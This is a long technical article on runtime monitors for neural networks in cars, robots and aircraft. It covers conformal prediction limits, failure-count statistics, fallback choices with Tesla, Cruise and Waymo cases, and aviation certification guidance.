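With conformal prediction, engineers first choose an acceptable error rate, and the method then computes a threshold from held-out data. The guarantee from Römer and colleagues covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. To limit the rate of missed failures, engineers need examples of failures for calibration.

The rate is also an average over all cases, so a monitor could meet a 5% target while having a much higher error rate in some conditions. If 90% of flights take place in daylight with an error rate of 1%, and 10% at dusk with an error rate of 41%, the average is 5%.

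The proof also requires exchangeability, which means that swapping a calibration image with an operating image must make no statistical difference. Video does not meet this condition because each image resembles the one before it. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) adds that hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour shift the distribution, so the guarantee does not strictly hold for deployed robots.

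The robot monitors treat a whole attempt as one case, which reduces the first problem but leaves far fewer cases. Xu and colleagues set a 5% false-alarm level for their spill-cleaning robot, but used only 12 to 18 successful attempts to determine the width of the threshold band. A finite threshold can guarantee 5% only with at least 19 such attempts. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) describes its error level as approximate because it leaves out the correction for small samples. With 20 attempts and a 5% target, leaving it out raises the guaranteed limit on the error rate to 9.5%.

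A change in conditions does not always make the threshold unreliable. In simulation, Xu and colleagues raised a camera by 10 centimetres partway through each task, and thresholds calibrated in ordinary conditions still worked well. Such thresholds did not work well on the real robot with the crumpled towel. The calibration data alone could not have shown which change would make them unreliable.

The safety engineers' objection is much stronger for missed failures than for false alarms. A limit on false alarms in ordinary operation only requires ordinary operation to resemble the calibration data. If the alarm sounds more often in snow, the aircraft may lose some usable images, but the extra alarms could be a reasonable precaution. A limit on missed failures must also hold in snow, where the network may fail in ways that the calibration data do not contain.

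### Giving some calibration data more weight

If engineers know how conditions will change, they can adjust the calibration data to match. Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration image a weight $w(x)$, which is how much more common such images will be in operation than in calibration. For a new image $x$, the threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} w(x_i)}{\sum_{j} w(x_j) + w(x)} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

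Suppose 10 of 100 calibration images show dusk, but half of the images in operation will. Each dusk image then gets a weight of 5 and each daylight image a weight of 0.56, so the 10 dusk images together count as much as the other 90. If only one calibration image showed dusk, its weight would be 50. A new dusk image would then account for a third of the total weight, and no finite threshold could reach 90%. The system would have to allow every possible answer, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless for landing an aircraft.

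According to *KMM-CP* (2026), the method assumes that the calibration data cover the new conditions and that only the inputs change, not their relation to the correct answers. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026), which uses laboratory data, points out that reweighting inputs cannot correct for a change in that relation.

The weights must also be right, but in practice engineers have to estimate them. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (Lou and Luo, 2026) describes this case as an open problem and addresses it with bounds that depend on the estimation error. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) proves that the guarantee weakens by at most the average error in the weights. If the weights are wrong by 0.2 on average, a 90% guarantee could fall as low as 70%.

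Large weights also make the calibration set less informative. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) gives an example in which one condition is about 21 times as common in operation as in calibration. Some bounds then divide the size of the whole calibration set by 21, so 2,100 images would count as 100.

Kotla (2026), in *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Lab-to-Track Thermal Transfer in EV Motorsport Powertrains*, tested the method on recordings from battery cells. A model predicted how fast a cell warms up, with an error bound meant to hold 95% of the time. When calibrated on a city driving pattern at room temperature, the bound held for 95.0% of the city data but only 70.1% of the data from a motorway pattern at 45°C. Weighting raised the motorway figure to 72.4%.

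The model's inputs described the current, voltage and power but not the surrounding temperature, so reweighting them may have been unable to account for the extra heat. The experiment used one type of cell, and its "true" temperatures came from a physical formula instead of a thermometer. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about weighting in general, but it shows that a reasonable attempt can leave most of the loss uncorrected.

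### Adjusting the threshold during operation

Adaptive conformal prediction widens the error margin after each miss and narrows it after each hit, so engineers do not need to know what will change. The monitor that predicted collisions of small racing cars worked this way. *When World Models Lie* (2026) applies the method to robot safety analysis and notes that its guarantee on the long-run error rate holds without assumptions about the distribution of the data.

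The method achieves this by making the margin infinite when necessary. With the same 10% target and step size of 0.05 as in the earlier example, three misses in a row lower the error level used to set the margin from 0.1 to below zero, and the margin becomes infinite. An infinite margin prevents misses, but the monitor must then raise an alarm at every step until the level is positive again, which takes at least eight steps. With a step size of 0.005, the margin is steadier, but the monitor can miss 23 times in a row, or for 2.3 seconds at ten predictions per second, before the margin becomes infinite.

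*Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) tested several versions of the method on artificial data with a target of 90% correct intervals. The established versions averaged 91% to 96%, but over windows of 250 steps they adapted poorly after a sudden change. Performance in those windows would matter more to pilots and drivers than the average would.

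Like the CUSUM monitors, the method needs the true answer soon after each prediction, as *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) explains. Without that answer, the monitor cannot learn that its margin was too small when a network mistakes a road for a runway.

### Testing whether conditions have changed

Engineers can also test exchangeability during operation and stop relying on the guarantee if the test fails. Conformal test martingales do this by betting on p-values. Each new score's p-value is roughly the share of earlier scores that are at least as high. If the data are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, so no betting strategy makes money on average.

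Suppose the test starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 whenever an image's p-value is below 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise. If the data are exchangeable, the probability that the stake ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the machine runs. If a change makes 80% of the p-values fall below 0.5, the stake reaches 1,000 after about 37 images.

But the test can miss even a large change. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a drastic change that leaves the p-values evenly spread, even though the scores were computed with full knowledge of the original distribution. False alarms are a more common problem with cameras. Successive images are not exchangeable even in ordinary conditions, so a test applied to every image may raise an alarm when nothing has changed. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes this difficulty in forecasting systems, where overlapping forecasts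 and continual retraining can strengthen the dependence between scores.

A correct alarm also doesn't show how much the error rate has risen. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that standard tests detected a change in all eight supply-chain prediction tasks, but the test results had almost no correlation with how much reliability the predictions lost. Similarly, in Kotla's battery data, ensemble disagreement flagged 5% of the city data and 9.3% of the motorway data, while the share of values outside the bound rose from 5% to 30%.

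### How many failures a claim needs

Engineers can avoid these assumptions by testing the finished monitor on failures and counting the misses. If the true miss rate is $p$, the probability of seeing no misses in $n$ independent failures is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below $p$, this probability must be at most 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

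| Claimed miss rate | Failures needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| below 10% | 29 |
| below 5% | 59 |
| below 1% | 299 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 |

To claim with 95% confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1% of failures, it must be tested on 299 failures if it catches them all, or 473 if it misses one. Robot experiments are much smaller. Xu and colleagues ran 50 attempts with a crumpled towel, of which 21 failed. Even a monitor that caught all 21 could only support a claim that it misses fewer than about 13% of such failures.

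The failures must also be independent. Three hundred images that the network gets wrong during one foggy approach are closer to one case than to 300, because the monitor will probably catch nearly all of them or nearly none. If the network fails once every 100 hours of flight, collecting 300 independent failures takes 30,000 hours. After retraining the network, engineers would have to collect failures again or show that the old ones are still relevant.

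False alarms are much easier to measure than missed failures, because engineers don't need any failures to occur and can use any flight in normal conditions as evidence. After 300 hours of ordinary flight without a false alarm, they can claim with 95% confidence that the average rate is below one per 100 hours, if false alarms occur independently.

### Where unforeseen failures would come from

Engineers can obtain failures faster by causing them, for example by taping over a lens, simulating fog or placing extra objects in front of a robot. Rajaprakash and colleagues did this on a real robot arm, and their calibration data for one model included 49 failures, 21 of them in altered scenes or with altered instructions. They state that their method does not restore the formal guarantee, and that detection may still get worse under changes they did not include. Similarly, 300 simulated failures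 in fog could support a claim about simulated fog, but they provide no evidence about failures caused by a dog on the runway.

A random sample of failures from real service would include kinds that nobody had thought of, in proportion to how often they occur. To collect one, people would have to label ordinary recordings as well as those that triggered an alarm. Otherwise the sample would leave out failures that neither the monitor nor the crew noticed, and the measured miss rate would be too low.

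Such a sample can also be used to estimate the probability that the next failure will be of a new kind. In a method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the estimate is the share of failures in the sample that are the only one of their kind. If 15 of 300 failures are the only ones of their kind, about 5% of future failures will be of kinds missing from the sample. The 1% claim allows for these, since rare kinds had a fair chance of appearing among the 300, but it holds only while service conditions stay the same. For example, failures collected on summer flights cannot support a claim about flights in snow.

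## What the system should do after an alarm

Some safety engineers want the machine to stop whenever there is serious doubt about a learned component. A single fixed response is easy to build and test, and it doesn't rely on software to assess risks in an emergency. Others point out that stopping can be dangerous. A drone can't switch off its motors in the air, and a ventilator that shuts down because of doubts about its software may kill the patient. A car that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cars that stopped on freeways before the impacts, though it is unclear why they stopped. Handing control to the driver avoids the stop, but the driver may be looking at a phone or asleep.

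### Comparing the risks

Both sides can agree on a general rule, which is to fall back when the expected harm of continuing is greater than the expected harm and cost of the fallback. Suppose the network is wrong with probability $p$, continuing with a wrong network causes an average harm $H$, and continuing with a correct one causes none. If the fallback causes an average harm $F$ and has a cost $c$, such as lost time, measured in the same units, the machine should fall back when

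$$pH > F + c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{F+c}{H}.$$

Suppose a car is on a motorway when its monitor raises an alarm about the network that tracks the traffic ahead. Suppose also that about 9% of the alarms are justified, as in the earlier example of a network that is wrong on one image in 1,000, so $p$ is 9%. The table gives invented risks of a serious crash for three responses and does not account for the delay.

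| Response | Risk if the network is right | Risk if it is wrong | Average risk after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0% | 20% | 1.8% |
| Slow down and leave a longer gap | 0.1% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Stop in the lane | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Stopping in the lane is slightly worse than ignoring the alarm, and slowing down is much better than either. If the car had side radar and could reach the hard shoulder with a 0.3% risk whether or not the network was right, pulling over would be best.

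False alarms matter even more over a long period. If the car had a false alarm every ten hours and stopped in its lane each time, those stops would cause a serious crash about every 500 hours.

For an aircraft near landing, the same alarm leads to a different decision. Suppose the network that locates the runway has a probability $p$ of 9% of being wrong, and continuing with a wrong position causes an accident one time in 10. Breaking off the approach and climbing away causes an accident one time in 100,000, and the airline considers the fuel and delay as bad as another 1-in-100,000 chance of an accident. The aircraft should then climb away if $p$ is above 0.02%. At 9%, continuing is 450 times worse than climbing away, so almost any credible alarm justifies a new approach.

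The decision changes if the aircraft is short of fuel. If climbing away carries a 1% risk because the aircraft may not reach another runway, the threshold rises to about 10%, and the alarm no longer justifies climbing away. Landing by hand is a better option if the pilot can see the runway. A second approach also doesn't help if snow beside the runway caused the alarm, because the snow will still be there. The aircraft then needs another way to land or another airport.

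Nobody knows these probabilities precisely, but the machine doesn't always need precise figures to choose a response. With the risks in the motorway table, slowing down is the best of the three responses for any $p$ between 0.7% and 39%. Engineers can work out such ranges in advance and store the resulting rule, so the on-board software only has to look up the response. A fixed response also depends on a judgement about risk, since a rule that always stops the car rests on the assumption that stopping is nearly harmless.

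### Responses between carrying on and stopping

Slowing down helps against many kinds of error, including undiagnosed ones. At a deceleration of 6 m/s², a car needs 75 metres to stop from 30 m/s but only 33 metres from 20 m/s. The planner can also widen its margins, for example by leaving a longer gap or not overtaking. These steps are easy to reverse, so a false alarm does little harm. However, the car must not drive so slowly that the traffic behind becomes the greater risk.

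The next option is to rely on another sensor. A radar can measure the distance to the car ahead while the sun dazzles the camera, and an aircraft can use satellite navigation when its vision system is in doubt. But radar may not distinguish a plastic bag from a child.

Handing over to a person can help with such questions of meaning, but people need time to understand the situation. They also pay less attention when the automation usually works well, which researchers call automation complacency, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The article reports that a Tesla struck a parked patrol car in California in October 2026 and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with the driver-assistance system on, but they have not confirmed that the system was active.

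A machine should therefore be able to act if the person doesn't respond. A car can pull over, or stop in its lane if it can't reach the roadside safely, and it can switch on its hazard lights and call for help. It still needs information about its surroundings to choose between the two stops, since pulling over blindly could be worse than stopping in the lane.

The machine need not try the responses in order. If a lockstep comparison shows that the main computer is calculating incorrectly, a separate controller should take over at once, because slowing down under the faulty computer's control makes little sense. A smear on the lens leaves more time to respond. The machine also needs a release condition, as in the Simplex architecture, to avoid switching back and forth.

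### Combining hardware, sensor and model signals

A machine with several monitors must combine their signals into one decision. The simplest way is a list of rules with priorities. A computer fault might override everything else, because a faulty computer can also produce a false confidence score. A blocked lens might trigger the washer, and an unfamiliar image might lower the speed limit. Rules are easy to inspect, but two monitors may trigger contradictory actions, and such conflicts can be hard to spot in a long list.

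A state machine organizes the rules by what the vehicle is already doing. A small version for a supervised car might look like this:

| State | Permitted driving | What moves the car to the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | up to 35 m/s | the model's score passes its threshold, or a sensor check fails |
| Cautious | up to 20 m/s with longer gaps, while asking the driver to take over | a second signal confirms the problem, or the driver doesn't respond within 8 seconds |
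| Safe stop | pull over, or stop in the lane | none: the car stays there until a person releases it |

The state machine has three states and four yes-or-no signals, which make only 48 combinations, so engineers can check its response to every one. But it turns each score into a yes or no, so it treats a score just above the threshold the same as an extreme one.

Probabilistic models keep more of that information. They start with the odds that the network is wrong and multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each signal, which is how much more often the signal occurs when the network is wrong than when it is right. For the car on the motorway, the alarm occurs 95% of the time when the network is wrong and 1% of the time when it is right, so the ratio is 95:

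$$\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times \frac{0.95}{0.01} = 0.095,$$

which corresponds to a probability of about 9%. Suppose radar now disagrees with the camera network, which happens 60% of the time when the network is wrong and 2% of the time when it is right. This second ratio of 30 raises the odds to 2.9 and the probability to 74%. By the figures in the motorway table, the car should now stop, even in its lane. If the radar had agreed with the camera, the probability would have fallen to 4%, and slowing down would have remained the best response.

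Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the signals are independent given whether the network is right or wrong. If an image monitor and a blockage detector always react together to the same mud, the second alarm adds no information, so the probability should stay at 9% and multiplying the odds again would be a mistake. A Bayesian network avoids this error by including mud as a cause of both alarms. Engineers then need to estimate how often mud occurs and how each monitor reacts to it, which may be hard.

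Another method combines the signals using safety arguments prepared in advance. Daniel Schneider and Mario Trapp began publishing on conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) around 2010. A ConSert lists what a component can guarantee and the conditions for each guarantee. Engineers examine the arguments before release, and the machine checks which conditions hold during operation.

A car's perception system could offer two guarantees, for example:

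- If the camera and radar are healthy, the lens is clear and the model monitor is quiet, it detects vehicles up to 150 metres away and measures their distance to within 2 metres.
- If only the radar is healthy, it detects them up to 80 metres away and measures their distance to within 5 metres.

The driving function has its own certificate, which permits 35 m/s with the first guarantee, 25 m/s with the second, and only a safe stop if neither holds. If the brakes begin to act 0.8 seconds after a stationary vehicle comes within range, the car needs about 130 metres to stop from 35 m/s and 72 metres from 25 m/s, so it can stop with some distance to spare at either limit. When mud covers the lens, the first guarantee lapses and the limit drops to 25 m/s, without anyone having to foresee that combination of car, sensor and fault.

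ConSerts suit machines whose parts change, such as a tractor that works with implements from several manufacturers. But the guarantees depend on the checks behind them. If glare blinds the camera and no monitor detects it, the car will keep driving at 35 m/s even though its certificate no longer holds.

### Fitting the response into the available time

The machine has to detect the problem, decide what to do and complete its response before harm occurs:

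$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{respond}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

A car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with 100 metres of visibility reaches a stationary object 3.3 seconds after it comes into view. Braking at 6 m/s² takes 75 metres, which leaves 25 metres, or 0.8 seconds, before the car must start to slow. If the brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, the monitor and the decision logic have 0.3 seconds, or three images at ten per second. If the system acts only after three alarms in a row, it uses all of that time even when the monitor raises an alarm on every image.

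The delay therefore limits how fast a car can safely drive in fog. The next table shows the highest speed from which the car can stop within 100 metres, for each assumed delay between the object coming into view and the start of braking.

| Who brakes | Delay | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| The car | 0.8 s | 30 m/s (109 km/h) |
| An attentive driver | 2.5 s | 23 m/s (82 km/h) |
| A driver who has to look up and work out what is wrong | 6 s | 14 m/s (50 km/h) |

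A car that relies on an inattentive driver should slow down as visibility falls, without waiting to detect an obstacle. Slowing down while it alerts the driver also gives the driver more time to respond. A car travelling at 30 m/s closes a 100-metre gap in ten seconds if the vehicle ahead is moving at 20 m/s, but in just over three seconds if that vehicle is stationary, so an alert that is early enough in flowing traffic could be far too late at the end of a queue.

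An aircraft on a normal 3-degree approach at 70 m/s descends at about 3.7 m/s. If it loses 15 metres of height while breaking off the approach, an alarm at 60 metres leaves 12 seconds to decide, but an alarm at 20 metres leaves only 1.4 seconds. The monitor's alarms are most useful early in the approach, when the runway is still small in the image and the network's position estimate is least accurate.

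### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

A US investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises, centres on the timing of such a warning. FSD relies only on cameras to view the road. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and introduced software to detect when the cameras' view was no longer clear enough. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, calls this software a degradation detection system.

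NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after four reported crashes. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency was reviewing nine crashes, one of them fatal, when it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

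In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or it warned the driver only immediately before the crash. The agency found more such crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. A warning that late can do little. A car travelling at 30 m/s, one second from a stationary vehicle, would still hit it at about 23 m/s (84 km/h) even if full braking began instantly.

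Tesla began developing an update to the system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's own analysis found that having the update installed might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them. NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. The agency also believes that Tesla may have reported too few crashes because of gaps in the company's data.

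On 2 July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for the parts of the time budget separately. For each type of poor visibility, Tesla had to state:

- how long the system takes to recognize the problem after it comes into view;
- how long it then takes to decide whether to stay on;
- how soon it alerts the driver;
- how much time passes between the alert and FSD switching itself off.

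NHTSA also asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A driver who isn't looking at the screen could hear a chime but would miss a change of colour. Its other questions were about the monitor's counts of correct and false detections, and an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to how Tesla understood the limits of cameras.

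NHTSA also wants to know how Tesla reduced needless braking in poor visibility and whether this made the system miss more real hazards. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that, on the day it sent the letter, the agency closed a separate investigation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard. The closure suggests that Tesla may be able to accept somewhat more false alarms, at least if the response is mild, but it doesn't show that visibility alarms had caused the braking or that more sensitive alarms would be harmless.

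Tesla says FSD is an assistance system and that drivers must pay attention and intervene when necessary, according to Reuters (2026). On this view, the driver can see fog or low sun directly and doesn't need to wait for a warning. Tesla also said on an April 2025 earnings call that a method it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras.

The first argument is weaker because Tesla did not consistently tell drivers to expect trouble. NHTSA's letter cites Tesla's claim on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a post by its chief executive, Elon Musk, saying it can operate in all conditions. The agency suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, had already told Tesla she was concerned about a function that might encourage drowsy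 drivers to use FSD, which requires an attentive driver. NHTSA has asked for test results on photon counting, but better images in glare would not by themselves help in thick dust or fog.

NHTSA has not established that the cars have a defect. Calculating a crash rate from the nine crashes would require the distance driven in poor visibility, but the agency has so far asked Tesla only for total monthly mileage in each driving mode. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those on the crashes, driver alerts and false braking. The agency must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, and Digital Trends described the investigation as still under way in October 2026.

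### The Cruise pullover

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but hit her too. It stopped, then pulled to the right to get out of traffic while she was trapped underneath, according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Motors recalls all Cruise robotaxis after one dragged a pedestrian* (2023).

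The taxi dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7 miles per hour. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said this probably made her injuries worse, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *GM's Cruise recalls all its driverless cars after pedestrian hit and dragged* (2023).

The taxi detected the collision, but its software misclassified it as a side impact. Pulling over after a minor sideswipe clears the lane and protects the passengers, but any movement is dangerous when a person is under the car. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes the defect as a collision detection system that could make the car pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

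This case supports the engineers who prefer an immediate stop. The car was already stationary, and moving it safely required knowing what was underneath. A rule that kept it in place until a person had checked would have blocked a lane but prevented the dragging. A fallback that requires movement needs its own evidence that the path is clear, and sensors aimed far down the road may not detect someone lying against the wheels.

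Cruise (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such collisions would be rare among the 950 vehicles that NHTSA says the recall affected. At that rate, a fleet of a million cars, each driving 10,000 miles a year, would have between 100 and 1,000 of them annually.

Developers can also overlook this kind of harm if their crash records end at the first impact. Two of Cruise's reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later accepted a consent order over its incomplete crash reports. Recordings used to test a fallback have to continue until the machine and everyone around it are safe.

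### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Some Waymo robotaxis stopped before intersections and others stopped in the middle of them, so other drivers had to swerve around the cars (Fortune, 2025).

Waymo's cars treat a broken traffic light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, and occasionally ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The staff advise the car but don't drive it, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). This is a reasonable rule for a single broken light. During the power failure, however, the cars sent more confirmation requests than the company could answer, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo said that its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark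 signals that day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025).

Suppose 500 cars share 20 remote advisers, who each need 30 seconds per request and so can answer 40 requests a minute between them. If each car normally asks for help once every 20 minutes, the advisers receive 25 requests a minute and can keep up. During a power cut, each car might ask after every five minutes of driving. The advisers can keep only about 200 cars moving at that rate, because 200 cars generate 40 requests a minute. The other 300 stand still, and each request takes an average of 7.5 minutes, including the wait.

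The expected harm of a fallback depends on how many machines use it at once. One car that waits half a minute for advice delays a few people, but hundreds of cars waiting at once can block the streets, including for ambulances and fire engines. A decision rule that evaluates each car separately will not account for this, and tests that disable one traffic light at a time will not reveal it.

Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) describes a debate about whether Waymo's cars were right to stop. Stopping may have prevented collisions at intersections where human drivers were behaving unpredictably, but nobody has published a comparison of the risks of stopping and continuing to drive. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled traffic lights.

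Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in groups. It suspended the service and resumed it the following evening. A later software update gives the cars more information about regional power cuts, which could let them proceed with fewer requests for advice. In the calculation with 500 cars, requesting advice every 15 minutes instead of every five would be enough to prevent the queue. A car can also request advice before it enters an intersection, so that it does not block cross traffic if the answer is slow.

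## Whether a monitor can count as safety evidence

A manufacturer must show a regulator that an aircraft or medical device that depends on a learned component is safe enough before selling it. Many manufacturers would like to use the monitor as part of that evidence. Nobody can prove that a neural network will always find the runway, but the network may not need such strong proof if a monitor rejects its bad answers. Sceptics reply that the monitor is often another trained model, or has thresholds set using the same images as the network, so the manufacturer now has to defend two unproven components.

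### Multiplying failure rates

Suppose a network fails once in 1,000 hours and its monitor misses 1% of failures. If the two are independent, an undetected failure occurs once in 100,000 hours. Now suppose that a share $\beta$ of the network's failures always defeats the monitor too. If $\lambda$ is the network's failure rate and $m$ is the monitor's miss rate for all other failures, the rate of undetected failures is

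$$\lambda_u = \lambda\,[\beta + (1-\beta)\,m].$$

| Failures that defeat both ($\beta$) | Monitor's miss rate for the rest ($m$) | One undetected failure every |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 100,000 hours |
| 10% | 1% | 9,200 hours |
| 10% | 0.01% | 10,000 hours |
| 1% | 1% | 50,000 hours |

When 10% of failures are shared, making the monitor a hundred times better at catching the rest adds only about 800 hours, while reducing the shared failures to 1% adds about 41,000 hours.

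Multiplying is still legitimate if the miss rate comes from the right failures. For a network failure $F$ and a miss $M$,

$$P(F \text{ and } M) = P(F)\,P(M \mid F),$$

and this holds without any assumption of independence. An engineer who tests the monitor on a fair sample of this network's failures in service measures $P(M \mid F)$ directly, shared failures included. The trouble starts when the miss rate comes from failures that are easier to collect. The out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor of Dario and colleagues missed none of the runway detector's errors under strong noise but about 80% of them on ordinary images. A calculation based on the noise test would have promised no undetected failures at all.

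Under guidance for large aircraft, catastrophic failures should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If the monitor were the only protection against this network's failures, it could miss at most one in a million of them. Supporting a miss rate that low by testing would take about three million independent failures, or three billion hours of flight. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from the design, including reasons to believe that the network and the monitor will not fail together.

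### How a network and its monitor fail together

Systems developed separately can still fail together. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers each independently wrote a program to the same specification. Across a million tests, several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

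A network and its monitor often share training data as well as a specification. Suppose a taxiway is labelled as the runway in forty training images. The network learns to put its box on such taxiways. A nearest-neighbour monitor stores the same forty images as familiar, so it accepts the error. Hodge and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 OOD detection methods in which wrong labels in the training data clearly reduced overall performance. They also point out that a shortage of unusual examples limits what both the model and its detector learn.

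Sharing features with the model can also make a monitor less independent. Hodge and colleagues distinguish filters, which are part of the monitored model, from wrappers, which are separate algorithms around it. A filter is efficient, but its performance depends on the model's. A wrapper can give a more independent judgement, although many wrappers work with only one model. However, separate software does not guarantee independence. Box abstraction can run as a separate program on a separate processor and still share every blind spot in the network's features.

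The camera, the software that resizes the images and the written description of the operating conditions can also cause shared failures. If nobody thought of floodwater on the runway, it will probably be missing from the training images, the tests and the monitor's rules.

A safety layer can share some components with the system it backs up without harm. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) analyses a car in which a verified safety layer backs up a learned obstacle detector. The safety layer can also use the output of a learned lane detector and keep its formal guarantee, if the lane detector is independent of the obstacle detector. The car already needs correct lane detection to drive safely, so using it in the safety layer adds no new dependence. The guarantee covers failures of the obstacle detector alone, not faults that disable both detectors, such as a blinded shared camera.

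Independence also doesn't make a weak monitor useful. On ordinary runway images, Dario and colleagues' three monitors missed errors close to independently, yet together they still missed about half of the detector's errors.

### What aviation authorities ask for

EASA's most detailed published guidance is Issue 2 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (March 2024), which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA offers it to applicants until formal rules exist, and calls it a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance. EASA may still refer to it in the documents for a particular certification project, which can give it practical force.

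Torens and Gupta (2025), in *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, interpret the certification guidance as requiring that environmental conditions be supervised during operation and checked against the training distribution. On this reading, applicants are expected to have a monitor, so having one does not earn them relief from other requirements. The concept paper's chapter on safety risk mitigation does allow some relief. Applicants who cannot meet every objective for assuring and explaining a network may address the remaining risk by monitoring its output in real time and switching to a conventional backup. This cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment.

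Applicants must also show that they have covered the operational design domain (ODD) completely, according to Stefani (2026). Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues looked for ways to do this in *MLEAP*, a study that EASA commissioned and published in May 2024. They identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, but none of the methods they tested could isolate even a few of them. The results were encouraging, but experts needed to interpret them carefully.

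If an OOD monitor's training set lacks images of wet runways, the monitor will probably reject them, which reduces the system's availability. Irrelevant training data can reduce safety instead. For example, a monitor for a clear-weather system may accept fog as in-distribution if its training set includes foggy approaches.

*Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025) reports criticism that engineers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and cannot verify others at all. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools and methods to use.

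EASA is now turning the guidance into rules. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, affects aviation by amending the basic EU aviation regulation. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes the proposal as a generic framework, with another planned for 2026 to apply it in the rules for each area of aviation. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the binding regulations it intends to amend, including those on initial airworthiness and drones.

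EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to operations in which the person in charge is remote or absent. EASA took comments on the proposal until 12 August.

In a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that an AI tool an aviation organisation uses may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on an output without such verification, the tool needs qualification in proportion to the risk. This principle doesn't apply directly to on-board networks, but it shows how demanding the standard for verification credit can be, since a monitor that misses 5% of errors does not provide full verification.

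### Assurance levels and the Daedalean study

Aviation engineers assign each function a development assurance level, from A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic to E for those with no effect on safety. The level determines how rigorous the development must be. ARP4754, the industry's guideline for aircraft systems, already allows lower levels when an accident would require errors in two independent parts. If the result would be catastrophic, one part may be at level A and the other at level C, or both at level B.

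A monitor can reduce the proof required of a network, but only if the monitor is independent and meets a high standard itself. The planned aviation standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, would restrict this further. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, the draft covers only supervised models that stop learning before deployment, and it can't be used above level C.

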